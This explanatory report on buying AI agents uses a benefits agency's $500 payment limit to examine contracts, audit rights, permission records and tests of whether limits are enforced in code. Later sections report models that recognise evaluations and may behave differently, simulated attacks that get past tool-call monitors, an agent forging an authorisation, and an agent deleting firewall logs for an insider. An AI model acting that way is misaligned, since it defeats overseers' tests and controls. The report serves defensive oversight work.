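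In *Final EU model contractual AI Clauses available*, Sanchez-Graells criticised the 2023 version of the clauses for setting almost no standards of its own and leaving most requirements to outside standards or to measures the parties devised. Its record-keeping article, for instance, referred to the "state of the art". The 2025 version instead requires traceability "appropriate to the Intended Purpose of the system", which is hardly more definite. A supplier could argue that a log of completed payments is appropriate, so an agency that also wants a record of refused payments should ask for it.

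### Australia's model clauses

Australia published AI model clauses on 17 March 2025, according to the Australian Government Solicitor's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) model clauses* (2025). The later contract template builds on them, techpartner.news' *DTA exploring AI use in tender evaluations* reports. The template covers AI systems that vendors supply as cloud services. Separate cyber-risk clauses apply to sellers that use AI to provide another service. According to the Australian Government Solicitor, these clauses require the buyer's approval, checks on the AI's outputs and records of its use, and they include their own audit clause.

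The template's main audit clause lets auditors inspect the seller's operational practices, security procedures and any other matters the buyer considers relevant to the contract. An optional clause adds the seller's risk assessments, reliability records and documents about the system's "design, development, implementation, functioning and decommissioning". The benefits agency could use this optional clause to ask for the design of the harness. Without it, the agency would probably have to argue that the design is "relevant to this Contract", and the vendor might disagree.

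The logs must record the system's decisions and outputs, and events that point to a risk to people's safety or rights. The agency would still have to specify that a refused payment request counts as a decision, because a vendor might log only the final result.

These rights are only as useful as the seller's records. In *The DTA's model AI clauses*, the law firm Mallesons discusses a clause that bans certain AI systems from a seller's supply chain. It says sellers will have to consider how to show that they comply, and may not currently do so in a way that anyone could audit. A vendor that has not recorded where its agent's limits are enforced would have the same problem.

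### What vendors offer in their standard terms

Buyers who accept a vendor's standard terms get much less. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compared 14 policy documents from nine providers of AI coding tools, as they stood in February 2026. Two researchers coded each clause by how it handled ownership, liability, data and acceptable use. The providers gave users rights in the tools' output and made users responsible for whether it was correct and lawful.

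| Provider | Responsibility for results | Liability and indemnity |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Customer must check that output is accurate and suitable | Some enterprise customers get an indemnity for outputs, but not if they disabled or ignored relevant safety features |
| Anthropic (consumer terms) | Use of the service and its "Actions" is at the customer's own risk | Capped at the greater of what the customer paid and $100 |
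| Replit | Replit accepts none for accuracy | Customer covers Replit's losses from the customer's use |
| JetBrains | Customer is "solely responsible" for what it submits | Customer covers claims about its inputs and outputs |
| GitHub Copilot | Customer must ensure that suggestions break no law and infringe no rights | — |

Anthropic's terms place the risk of both what its product writes and what it does on the user. They define "Actions" to include manipulating software and interacting with other systems. Treude argues that terms like these treat whatever an agent does as the user's own act, however little the user had to do with it. That is reasonable for a tool that suggests a line of code to a programmer, but less reasonable for one that pays 20 claims before anyone reviews them.

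These are largely general and consumer terms. An agency would normally sign a business agreement, but those agreements are not very different on the main points. Barry reports in *AI Terms of Service Hope You Don't Read the Fine Print* that every major enterprise provider disclaims warranties of accuracy and typically caps damages at the previous 12 months' fees. IAPP's *Contracting around AI* adds that customers can pay more for enterprise plans with higher caps.

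The Australian template is far more generous to buyers. It caps liability at three times the total contract price unless the parties agree on another figure, and the cap does not apply to some breaches, including breaches of confidentiality and privacy. On a three-year contract at $200,000 a year, the cap would be $1.8 million, compared with $200,000 under a typical vendor's cap.

Contract data suggest that AI vendors promise less than other software companies. Mack, in *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, uses figures from TermScout, a company that certifies contracts. Only 17% of the AI contracts warranted that the product would match its documentation, compared with 42% of contracts for software sold as an online service. Also, 17% of the AI contracts committed the vendor to comply with all applicable laws, compared with 36% of the online software contracts. Liability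 caps were only slightly more common in AI contracts, at 88% compared with 81%. Mack calls the contracts a "sampling" and doesn't say how many there were, so small differences between these percentages mean little.

The documentation warranty matters most for an audit. If the manual states that the agent's payment service refuses anything above $500 without an approval, the warranty makes that statement a promise an auditor can check. Many vendors' manuals may contain no such statement. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026), an analysis of the terms for generative AI services, found that no provider clearly described its service's features and all reserved the right to change the service without notice.

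Evidence on audit rights is thin and contradictory. TermScout's *What Buyers Actually Want to Know About Your AI Terms* states that most AI contract terms do not mention them. *AI Clauses in Commercial Contracts* (2026), a guide by the contract-software company ThoughtRiver, says they are becoming standard, while accuracy warranties remain in dispute. Both companies sell services to people who negotiate contracts, and neither gives a count to support its claim.

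One possible explanation is that audit rights are common in negotiated deals and rare in the terms vendors post online. Morgan Lewis' *Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts* partly supports this. It describes sophisticated buyers of agents pushing for audit rights and performance warranties, vendors resisting some of them, and the balance slowly shifting. That shift does not yet appear in public filings. Bloomberg Law's *AI's Risks Fly Under Contract Drafters' Radar* (2026) searched more than 670 publicly filed technology agreements signed since the start of 2023 and found that AI-specific terms were rare.

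European buyers have one audit right regardless of what the vendor prefers. The General Data Protection Regulation requires a company that processes personal data for a customer to let the customer audit how it meets its data-protection duties. The right would apply to the benefits agent because it reads claimants' files, but would not clearly extend to a payment limit.

### Rules for banks and other regulated firms

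Financial firms in the EU have much stronger rights under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025 and prescribes terms for their contracts with technology suppliers. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026) cites the EU's financial rules as an example for AI contracts generally, because they show the value of written responsibilities, access rights, exit arrangements and controls on subcontracting.

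DORA's strictest terms apply where a service supports a "critical or important" function. Paying claims would almost certainly qualify, so an insurer that bought an agent like the benefits agency's could rely on these terms. The contract must give the insurer, an auditor it appoints and its regulator "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit". They may take copies of relevant documents on site. The vendor must cooperate fully with on-site inspections and cannot use other contract terms or internal policies to obstruct the insurer, auditor or regulator.

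If an inspection would affect the rights of other customers, the buyer and vendor may agree on another form of assurance. A supplementary 2025 regulation extends the buyer's access to cover subcontractors that support the critical function. This would probably include a company that hosts the model for the vendor, but may well exclude a developer that only licenses its model and provides no continuing service.

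These rules would let the insurer find out where a limit is enforced, but they do not require the vendor to volunteer that information. DORA specifies who may audit and under what kind of contract, and the insurer decides what to examine. An insurer whose auditors reviewed only data centres and backup plans could comply with DORA for years without learning that its payment limit existed only as an instruction in a prompt.

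Elsewhere the rules are looser. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority expects banks and insurers to secure access and audit rights in material outsourcing contracts. In non-binding joint guidance from 2023, US banking regulators advise banks to consider a right to audit when they negotiate with suppliers. US health-privacy rules require a hospital's suppliers to open their records on patient data to the federal health department, but this requirement does not give the hospital a right to inspect an agent it has bought.

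### Certificates and reports that buyers accept instead

Buyers who cannot get or afford an audit often accept an assessment that the vendor has already commissioned. Three such assessments are common in sales of agents, and none is designed mainly to establish where a limit is enforced.

| Assessment | What the assessor examines | Whether it covers the location of the $500 limit |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 report | Controls the vendor has described, for security and sometimes for accurate processing, confidentiality or privacy | Only if the vendor lists the limit as one of its controls |
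| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | How an organisation manages AI, including its policies, risk assessments and suppliers | No |
| AIUC-1 certificate | An agent's safeguards and its behaviour under test, including its use of tools | Partly, through the safeguards on tools |

A SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion on a service provider's controls. For a Type 1 report the accountant examines the design of the controls on one date, and for a Type 2 report also tests whether they worked over several months. The vendor chooses the controls, within criteria set by the American accountants' professional body. If the benefits vendor listed "the harness rejects payments above the customer's limit without a recorded approval", the accountant would test that rule, and the agency would get almost exactly the evidence it needs. Most vendors are more likely to list staff access and encryption. A report can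 also leave out the vendor's suppliers, so the agency should check whether it covers the company that hosts the model.

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard, published in 2023, for managing AI within an organisation. A certificate shows that an outside body has found a working system of policies, responsibilities and reviews. It covers the organisation rather than the product, so a vendor could hold one while selling an agent whose only limits are instructions in its prompt. The Australian template has an optional clause requiring sellers to comply with the standard and supply evidence on request. That evidence might be more useful than the certificate if it includes the agent's risk assessment.

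AIUC-1 is the only one of the three written for agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which also arranges insurance for agents, launched it in 2025. The assessment combines a review of the vendor's safeguards with repeated technical tests. Among other things, the standard requires vendors to prevent agents from using tools in unauthorised ways, so it is more relevant to the $500 limit than the other two. But a vendor might satisfy an assessor with a mixture of fixed rules and reviewing models, and the agency cannot learn from a certificate which of them applies to its payments. The company also has a commercial interest in wide adoption of its standard.

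In each case the agency should ask for the full report behind the certificate and check whether the report includes the agency's own limit. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends keeping the vendor's certifications in a due-diligence file and updating the file whenever the model version changes.

### Why vendors resist, and what buyers can offer

Vendors have good reasons to dislike open-ended audits. The code and prompts of a harness may be most of what distinguishes their product, especially when competitors use the same model. An auditor with a copy of the security rules could leak them, and someone who knows how a check works can more easily get around it. Logs on a shared system may contain other customers' data. Audits are also expensive, and a vendor with 1,000 customers, each entitled to one audit a year, could face four new audits every working day.

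Brundage and colleagues accept that many details are legitimately confidential, and suggest ways to protect them. A few members of the audit team could view the most sensitive material at the company's offices under a strict nondisclosure agreement. If information is too sensitive to share even then, an AI system could summarize it. They note that companies already share confidential information with financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under controlled terms.

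An AI system's summary would be a poor way to settle the $500 question, because it would put a model between the auditor and the code. It would be much better for the auditor to read the code on site. The auditor needs to see only the rule, the source of the approval and the routes to the payment service, which should be a small part of the code. The vendor could keep the rest private, including its prompts for calculating benefits and its search methods.

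Customers can address the complaint about cost by sharing an audit. DORA's supplementary rules allow financial firms to pool their audits of a common supplier, and to use certificates and the supplier's own audit reports where appropriate. But for critical functions, a firm may not rely on those certificates and reports alone over time. It must also check that they cover the systems and controls it considers important, and keep its own right to audit the supplier. Public agencies could adopt the same arrangement. US states already buy much of their AI through cooperative contracts, so the state that negotiates a contract could include a joint audit and share the report with every agency that buys through it.

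An auditor that the vendor chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient, because it depends on the vendor for its next engagement. Brundage and colleagues propose mandatory disclosure of financial ties, standard terms that prevent vendors from shopping for a favourable auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and vendors. If the agencies jointly hired the auditor, they would avoid much of this problem, but they would have to fund the audit themselves.

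A shared audit will not cover everything, because agencies that buy the same agent will configure it differently. The joint auditor could confirm that the vendor's harness can block a payment in code and reads approvals from a record the model cannot write to. Each agency would still have to check that the rule is switched on in its own installation and that the threshold is set at $500.

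## What should a record of an agent's permissions contain?

A permission record lists what an agent may do, which tools and data it may use, whose authority it acts under, and which component enforces each limit. With this record, an auditor can find the component that should stop an unapproved payment without having to work out the agent's limits from prompts, code and logs. The formats already used to describe agents each leave out some of this information, so a buyer that wants a complete record has to specify its contents.

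### What belongs in an entry

The record should have a separate entry for each tool, because an agent may have wide powers over one system and almost none over another. Each entry begins with the agent's identity. IMDA recommends giving every agent its own identity that other systems can verify cryptographically, and recording whether it acts independently, for a particular person or in some other capacity.

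The entry also needs an accountable owner, though sources differ on who that should be. IMDA would accept a department, and the template in Song's method for specifying agents' behaviour has a space for a business role. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, want a named person, because responsibility tends to get lost in committees. They write mainly about AI developers, but the problem is just as common in public agencies. It's probably best to record both the post and its current holder, so that there is someone to question now and still an owner when that person leaves.

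The record should name each action the agent can take and the data it can reach, because "read" and "write" are too coarse to describe access. An agent with write access to a payment system might be able to request a payment, release one or change a claimant's bank details, and these actions carry very different risks.

The entry should then give the spending limit, the threshold for human approval, the enforcement point and its operator. It should also state what happens if the check fails. Song distinguishes a lookup that works and finds nothing from a lookup that fails. If the benefits agency's payment service finds no approval for a $740 payment, the case should go to an official. If the service cannot reach the approvals database, it should still refuse the payment, but the agency also needs to alert its technical staff because every large payment will be blocked.

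The last two items are evidence and an expiry date. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that the authority to stop a system is "a claim, not a fact" until somebody has used or tested it. A payment limit is also only a claim until then, so the entry should cite a dated test. It needs an expiry date because permissions outlast the reasons for them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical customer-support agent that keeps using authorisation decisions saved at startup. An attacker who takes over one of its components can use account functions that should have required a new check each time.

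### The entry for the payment tool

Below is a full entry for the benefits agency, assuming that the agency enforces the limit in its own payment service. The names, dates and test results are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Entry | PAY-01, version 3, approved 1 December 2026 |
| Agent | benefits-agent-01, with its own credential |
| Acts for | The claims department, or a named caseworker who starts the request |
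| Accountable owner | Head of claims payments, currently Maria Ortiz |
| Tool | request_payment, version 2.3 |
| Access | May create a payment request. May not release payments, record approvals or change bank details |
| Data | Case number, amount owed and account on file, for the claim in hand only |
| Spending limit | $500 in total on one claim without approval. No daily ceiling across claims |
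| Approval threshold | Anything above $500 on a claim needs an official with authority for that amount. Each approval covers one case and one exact amount, and works once |
| Source of the approval | The agency's approvals database, which the agent cannot write to |
| Enforcement point | Rule PAY-LIMIT in the payment service |
| Operator | The agency's payments team. The vendor has no login |
| Kind of control | Code-enforced |
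| If the check is unavailable | Refuse the payment, hold the request and alert the duty engineer |
| Delegation | Subagents may prepare a request but may not use this tool |
| Evidence | Copy of the rule as installed. Tests on 24 November 2026: $500.00 paid; $500.01 refused; second payment of $370 on one claim refused; $740 refused with the approvals database switched off |
| Expires | 31 May 2027, or on any change to the agent, the tool or the rule |

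A vendor might instead write only "payments limited to $500". That would summarize the table accurately, but a vendor could write the same words about a limit that exists only in the system prompt. To complete the full entry for that agent, the vendor would have to write "none" under "enforcement point" and state under "if the check is unavailable" that there is no check outside the model.

The source of the approval is just as important. If the vendor's harness relied on an "approved" field that the model fills in, the vendor could honestly name its harness as the enforcement point. Only the line about the source of the approval would show the agency that the control is mixed.

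A full entry also reveals gaps that nobody has dealt with. This one shows that there is no daily ceiling, so small wrong payments could still add up to a large sum. The head of claims payments is now responsible for deciding whether to accept that risk.

### Tool descriptions in the Model Context Protocol

Buyers are most likely to see an agent's tools described in the format of the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for connecting agents to tools. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found that 20 of the 30 agents it covers support the protocol. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement, developers download the protocol's main software kits nearly half a billion times a month.

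A server sends the agent a definition of each tool it offers. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the specification dated 28 July 2026, gives each definition a name, a description and an input schema, with an optional display title, icons, output schema and annotations. The definition has no standard field for an owner, a spending limit, an approval threshold or an expiry date.

The input schema could include part of the agency's limit by setting a maximum amount of $500, and the specification requires servers to validate their inputs. But then the agent could never request a larger payment that an official had approved. A more elaborate schema could require "approved" to be true above $500, but the model supplies that value, so the control would again be mixed.

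The annotations describe a tool's behavior with four true-or-false hints: whether the tool only reads, whether its changes may be destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it deals with outside systems. If the server supplies no hints, the agent's software should assume the worst on all four. Those defaults suit a payment tool, since calling it twice may pay a claimant twice, but a true-or-false hint can't express a sum of money.

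The specification also requires the agent's software to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. When the protocol's designers first discussed them, its co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers wondered how software could use a flag it could not trust. Another participant, Basil Hosmer, thought it should ignore annotations from untrusted servers. The designers compromised by calling every annotation a hint and letting the agent's software decide how much weight to give it. In March 2026 the maintainers wrote on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog that annotations "aren't enforcement", because a server can label a tool read-only and still delete files. They advise relying on deterministic controls for real guarantees.

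Hints are still useful when the server is trustworthy. An organisation that runs its own servers can require confirmation before an agent uses any tool marked as destructive. But if the benefits agency runs the payment server itself, it can enforce the limit there instead.

A buyer can fill in the "tool" and "access" lines of the record from the tool definitions. The specification lets a server show different tools to callers with different credentials, so the buyer should request the list with the agent's own credential, not an administrator's. The list can also change over time, so the buyer should date its copy.

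### Agent cards

Under the Agent2Agent protocol, which links agents to one another, an agent publishes an "agent card" at a standard web address so that other agents can find out what it does and how to contact it. specification.website's *A2A agent cards* lists the required fields: name, description, version, interfaces, capabilities, default input and output formats, and skills. Optional fields include the provider, the login methods the agent accepts and a digital signature. None of these fields records a spending limit or an enforcement point.

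Ghumare (2026) explains in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, that the skills on an agent's card consist of names, tags and examples with no agreed meaning. The benefits agent's card might list a skill called "pay claims", tagged "benefits", and the format would not require the vendor to add that large payments need approval.

Card signatures can also mislead a buyer. A valid signature shows that nobody has altered the card since the holder of a particular key signed it. As Ghumare points out, whoever relies on the card must still decide whether to trust the organisation behind the key. Nor is a signature evidence that the card's contents are accurate. If a vendor signed a card that described its agent as "limited to $500", the signature would be valid whether or not the limit worked.

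These omissions are partly deliberate. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* explains that a card specifies how callers must log in, but each server sets the rules for what they may then do, because only the server has the information on which data and actions a caller may use. This is sensible for a communication protocol, but it means the card omits the permissions a buyer cares about, which are in the server's own rules.

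### Bills of materials and NIST's open questions

A software bill of materials, the component list mentioned in the six agencies' joint guidance, leaves out the rules a vendor has loaded into those components. It is useful to a permission record mainly because it identifies versions. If the agency tested the limit on version 4.1 of the harness and the latest bill of materials lists 4.2, the evidence in the record is out of date.

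The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) may eventually provide a common basis for the identity fields. Its concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, came out in February 2026 and consists largely of questions. The questions include what information is essential to an agent's identity, whether that identity should be fixed or last only for a task, and how organisations should issue and revoke agents' keys. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, an Identiverse conference session notice, reports more than 600 formal responses and a planned project to demonstrate solutions. NIST has since published a summary of the comments and now takes feedback on a rolling basis, according to its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

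For now, a buyer therefore has to write out its identity requirements, because it can't yet just ask for "a NIST-compliant agent identity". It could require, for example, that the agent have a key no other agent shares, and that the buyer be able to revoke that key without the vendor's help.

### Policies that software can run

A machine-readable policy states permissions in a language that a program can apply directly. One such language is Cedar, an open-source project that Amazon started. A Cedar policy specifies who may take which action on what, and under which conditions. The agency's limit could look like this:

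```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"benefits-agent-01",
  action == Action::"RequestPayment",
  resource is Claim
)
when {
  context.claimTotalCents <= 50000 ||
  context.approvalOnRecord
};
```

The policy lets the agent request a payment on a claim if the claim's total, including the new payment, is at most $500 or if an approval is on record. Cedar refuses any request that no policy permits, and a "forbid" policy overrides a "permit" policy.

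If the payment service or harness runs this file, it is much stronger evidence than a description. A description can be wrong from the start or become outdated when the software changes, and neither error affects how the agent behaves. An error in the file does affect behavior, so a test can expose it. The file is also exact. "Payments limited to $500" leaves open whether a payment of exactly $500 needs approval and whether two payments on one claim count together, while the file specifies both. Anyone who opened ZTE's empty review-rule files would have seen the problem, which a manual describing the rules would have hidden.

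Even so, the policy does not show where its inputs come from or what enforces its decisions. Cedar receives the values of "claimTotalCents" and "approvalOnRecord" from the program that calls it. The limit is code-enforced if the payment service looks up both values in the agency's records, but with the same policy the control is mixed if the harness copies the approval from a field the model filled in. Cedar also only returns a decision, which the calling program must then enforce. The record therefore still needs the lines on the source of the approval, the enforcement point and its operator.

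The wording of a policy can also determine what happens when information is missing. Cedar skips any policy it cannot evaluate. If the claim total is missing, it skips the policy above and refuses the payment, as the agency wants. But if one policy permitted all payments and a second forbade unapproved ones above $500, Cedar would skip the second and allow the payment. Cedar's tools can catch many such errors before anyone installs the policy, but the agency should still test this case.

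Song's behaviour contract is a useful complement because it is written for business staff as well as engineers. It gives each rule a permanent number and has fields for an owner, a version and an approval status. It deliberately leaves tool names and the settings of the gateway that enforces the rules to separate engineering files, which refer back to the rule numbers. A buyer would need those files as well as the contract to know how the agent is made to follow the rules. Song offers worked examples but no controlled experiment, so there is no evidence yet that the method reduces errors.

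### When an agent acts for somebody else

An agent acting on a person's behalf should not give that person powers they lack. Otherwise a user with few permissions can get a more powerful agent to do what they could not do themselves, a problem known as the "confused deputy". In an example from the joint guidance, an update agent can write to every part of a company's devices. An insider who is not in the privileged IT group asks it to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow that and nothing checks the insider's.

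For spending, the rule is that the effective limit is the lower of the two:

effective limit = min(person's limit, agent's limit)

Suppose a trainee caseworker who may authorise only $200 asks the benefits agent to pay $450. The agent may pay up to $500 without approval, so a payment service that checks only the agent's identity will release the money. The service needs both the agent's identity and the requester's to apply the $200 limit, so the entry records whom the agent acts for. The service should take the caseworker's identity from the login system, because a name supplied by the model would be as unreliable as an "approved" field.

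This is harder when one agent serves many people. IMDA notes that existing login systems are usually designed for a single individual and work poorly for agents that act for several users with different permissions or create subagents.

Each hand-off to another agent needs a record too. The joint guidance would prohibit agents from starting unapproved delegations without "explicit expiry timers and recorded grant chains". A grant chain shows who gave which permission to whom at each step. In the benefits example, it might show that a caseworker asked the main agent to settle a claim, and that the main agent gave a second agent ten minutes' access to that claimant's file. If the second agent tried to open the file the next day, the file system should refuse, and the record would show that the agent's access had expired.

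No agent in the chain should pass on more authority than it received, so the formula uses the lowest limit anywhere in the chain. But three subagents that are each allowed to pay $500 could together pay $1,500 to one claimant, so the payment service's running total has to include requests from all of them.

The Agent2Agent protocol partly addresses approvals. As Ghumare describes it, an agent that needs authorisation can pause its task and pass the request back up the chain, to a person if necessary. Pausing does not itself grant authorisation, and an agent must not assume that a credential obtained for one interruption covers later messages. Ghumare also warns against sending credentials through the chain, because every agent along the way can read them.

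### How much vendors disclose

Vendors publish little of what a buyer would need to complete such a record. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* covers 30 agents as they stood at the end of 2025, with 45 entries for each. It found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 entries, or about 17%. The proportion was 66% for safety entries on the enterprise agents that organisations are most likely to buy.

| Part of the record | What the Index found among 30 agents |
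|---|---|
| Identity | 7 publish stable identifiers and network addresses; 1 signs its web requests |
| Limits | 9 have no documented guardrails |
| Monitoring | 12 offer no usage monitoring, or only a notice when users reach a rate limit |
| Stopping the agent | 20 document a way to pause or stop it |
| Evidence | 25 disclose no internal safety results; 23 have no public information on outside testing |

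A buyer may learn little even from an entry that has been filled in. HubSpot's Breeze agents require approval for actions by default, but agents that start automatically can run in the background without approval. An outside firm tested the product's security, but the Index found no published method or results. A permission record could therefore show that a test took place, but not that any particular limit works.

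Many vendors also describe the wrong component. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, the Index's lead author, Leon Staufer, says that many developers "tick the AI safety box" by concentrating on the underlying model. Only four of the 30 agents had a published safety report on the agent itself. The benefits agency cannot learn from a report on the model what the harness does with a $740 request.

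The Index measures only what developers disclose publicly, and a vendor would disclose more to a paying customer under a confidentiality agreement. Its researchers did not test the agents, and only 4 of the 30 developers sent substantive comments when invited to correct their entries. The Index also excludes products built for a single field, such as a benefits agent. Its figures are a reason for a buyer to ask for the missing information before signing, not proof that the controls are missing.

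### Agents missing from the register

A permission record covers only the agents somebody has registered. Many enterprise platforms now let staff build agents by filling in templates or connecting boxes on a screen, without involving the IT department. A caseworker might set one up under their own login to copy details from letters into claim files, and nobody else would know it existed.

There is little good evidence on how common this is. Survey respondents can hardly count agents they don't know about, and companies that sell software for finding hidden agents benefit from high estimates. General adoption figures show only that there are many opportunities for it to happen. In a 2025 survey by McKinsey, a consultancy that sells advice on AI, 62% of 1,993 respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. The Index, which cites the survey, warns that such estimates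 are prone to conflicts of interest and hype.

Network monitoring will not find every agent. The Index reports that 6 of its 30 agents identify themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser and connect from local or residential addresses, so their traffic looks like a person's.

The joint guidance recommends comparing the register with the agents that are running, and denying access to any agent or key that isn't registered. Denying access is the stronger measure because it doesn't depend on finding every agent first. If the benefits agency's payment service accepts requests only from registered keys, an unknown agent with its own key cannot pay anyone. An agent using a caseworker's login could still get through, so the agency also needs to prevent automated payment requests from staff logins, for instance by requiring a physical security key for each request.

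## Can a buyer verify which controls are in code?

A buyer can verify that a limit is in code, but only by testing the limit without the model or by examining the code. Watching the agent work is not enough. If an agent never overpays, code may be enforcing a limit, or the model may simply have followed its instructions so far.

Almost any customer can test an agent's behaviour, but the other verification methods usually require an audit right or the vendor's cooperation, unless the limit is in the buyer's own systems.

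### How much a clean test proves

The simplest method is to give the agent test claims above $500 and count the payments it makes without approval. If its true failure rate is p, the chance that it makes no such payments in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, which is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

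| Clean trials | Highest failure rate they allow | Unapproved payments in 5,000 cases at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 50 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 15,000 | 0.02% | 1 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 0.05 |

After 3,000 clean trials, the upper bound is still five unapproved payments a year. The agency would need 15,000 clean trials to lower that bound to one, and 300,000, or sixty years' worth of large claims, to keep the chance of any unapproved payment in a year to about 5%.

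Small test suites prove little. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) tests a monitor that checks the tool calls of simulated agents planning medical evacuations and supply convoys. None of nine hand-written attacks got past the monitor, but with so few trials the attacks' true success rate could have been as high as 29.9%. A larger set of randomly varied scenarios lowered that upper bound to 1.8%. It also exposed a bug, missed by the hand-written tests, that made the monitor refuse all 33 legitimate requests of one type.

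The bound also assumes that the test claims resemble real ones, so 3,000 runs of one $740 claim reveal almost nothing about other kinds of claim. Repeating a test can still catch an agent that handles the same case differently from one run to the next. Song counts a test case as passed only if the agent succeeds in every one of three to five runs. But an agent that mishandles a particular claim one time in ten still has a 59% chance of passing all five runs.

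Tests with fixed attacks can also make a weak control look as good as a strong one. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) reports simulated attacks on two coded checks, one naive and one hardened against tricks. Both let through 15% of single attempts at a disguised instruction. When the attacker could try up to 25 times and vary the details of each request, 85% of campaigns succeeded against the naive check and 31% against the hardened one.

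Even a perfect test result doesn't show whether the model never requested a forbidden payment or requested one and was refused. A tester can separate these cases by counting attempts as well as payments. When Aljumaily and colleagues ran two real open-weight models behind their strictest monitor, the models requested the attacker's action in 64% and 84% of attack episodes, but the monitor let it through in only 1.3% and 7.7%, so the code stopped most of the attempts. A model that reliably stops at $500 makes no such attempts, so the better the model behaves, the less a tester learns about the code behind it.

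### When the model recognises a test

Behavioural tests are also limited because the model may realise it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark for measuring this. They note that leading models can often recognise an evaluation, and that the results are less informative if the models then behave differently than they would in real use.

A model may recognise a test without saying so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites UK AI Security Institute results for two successive Claude models. When asked afterwards whether an interaction had been a test, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. The rate at which the models raised the subject unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also found such remarks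 to be very rare in its tests, and treats them as a lower bound on how often models recognise a test.

It is less clear how much this recognition changes what models do. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises conflicting evidence. In one study, reasoning models that said they were being tested behaved much as they did otherwise. In another, researchers trained a model to act differently when it recognised a test. One outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

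None of this work is about spending limits, and a model that follows a $500 rule in tests may well follow it in live use too. But the agency can reduce the risk with little effort by testing with disguised copies of closed cases instead of obvious test claims, such as one from "Test Person" for exactly $1,000. A fixed rule in code works the same way in tests and in live use, provided the vendor uses the same settings in both.

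### Replacing the model with a program

In substitution testing, the agency or the vendor sets up a test environment and connects the harness to a program of a few lines instead of the model. The program ignores its input and always returns the same tool call, a request to pay $5,000 on a test case with no approval.

If something refuses the payment, the refusal cannot depend on the agent's model, because the model is absent from the test. A single run is also much stronger evidence than a single clean run of the real agent, since fixed code makes the same decision each time it gets the same request in the same circumstances. The tester also needs two comparison runs, one with a $300 request and one with a $5,000 request that has a genuine approval on record. Both should go through. Otherwise the refusal might only mean that the test account is empty or the payment tool is broken.

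The table lists the predicted test result for each of the four places where the limit could be, and for the mixed control. The predictions are inferences from how each arrangement works, not published results.

| Where the limit sits | What happens to the $5,000 request | What a further run shows | Kind of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The payment goes out | No further run needed | Model-dependent |
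| Second model that reviews payments | The reviewer probably refuses it | With the reviewer replaced by a program that always answers "allow", the payment goes out | Model-dependent |
| Vendor's harness, using the agency's approval records | The harness refuses it | With every other model replaced too, the harness still refuses | Code-enforced for requests that go through the harness |
| Vendor's harness, using an "approved" field | The harness refuses it if "approved" is false | With "approved" set to true, the payment goes out | Mixed |
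| Agency's payment service | The payment service refuses it | Sent directly to the service with the agent's key, the request still fails | Code-enforced for payments that go through the service |

A hasty tester would mistake both the reviewing model and the "approved" field for controls in code, because the first request fails in each case. The tester therefore has to replace every model in the system, not just the main one, and try every value a model could supply.

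One control can also hide a fault in another. If the harness and the payment service both have a $500 rule, the harness will refuse the request before it reaches the payment service. The agency should therefore also test the payment service by sending it the request directly. Kekatos and colleagues saw this kind of masking in a simulation, where an agent forged an authorisation that satisfied one check and only a different check stopped the forbidden action.

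### Published tests of this kind

Several research groups have replaced the model with a scripted program, but to test their own designs rather than to classify a vendor's. Kekatos and colleagues wrote a planner that minimised evacuation time and had no information about the rules on sharing medical records. In 400 episodes, it broke those rules 77.0% of the time without the monitor and never with it, which puts the true rate with the monitor below about 1%. The monitor also reduced completed deliveries from 100% to 85%. In the abandoned episodes, the planner could not reach any permitted destination.

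An earlier, smaller experiment used a language model, Llama 3.2 3B, as the planner. Under attack, it broke the rules in 6 of 12 episodes without the monitor and in none of 12 with it. This confirms that the monitor works on requests from a real model, but with only 12 episodes, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 24%. The scripted planner gave much stronger evidence about the monitor because it attempted violations so often and took little compute to run.

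He and Yu (2026), in *KedgeFlow*, went further and assumed that an attacker controls the agent completely. KedgeFlow is a system for authorising agents' changes to computer infrastructure, and its test program always sent the attacker's version of the request. The system rejected requests that were unauthorised or differed from what had been approved. He and Yu also made 6,560 simultaneous attempts to use 82 single-use permissions, and each permission worked exactly once. The agency could copy this test by submitting ten payments at the same moment under one approval. The experiment ran on one computer with a simulated target, so it is weak evidence of how a large live system would perform.

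Tests like these can become routine. The lowest tier of Song's test scheme feeds prepared model responses to the code around the model. For approvals, it checks that the process stops before anything happens, and that the process then follows the contract whether the simulated official approves or rejects. In one of Song's examples, a small test suite of this kind caught a violation in under 0.05 seconds without calling a model.

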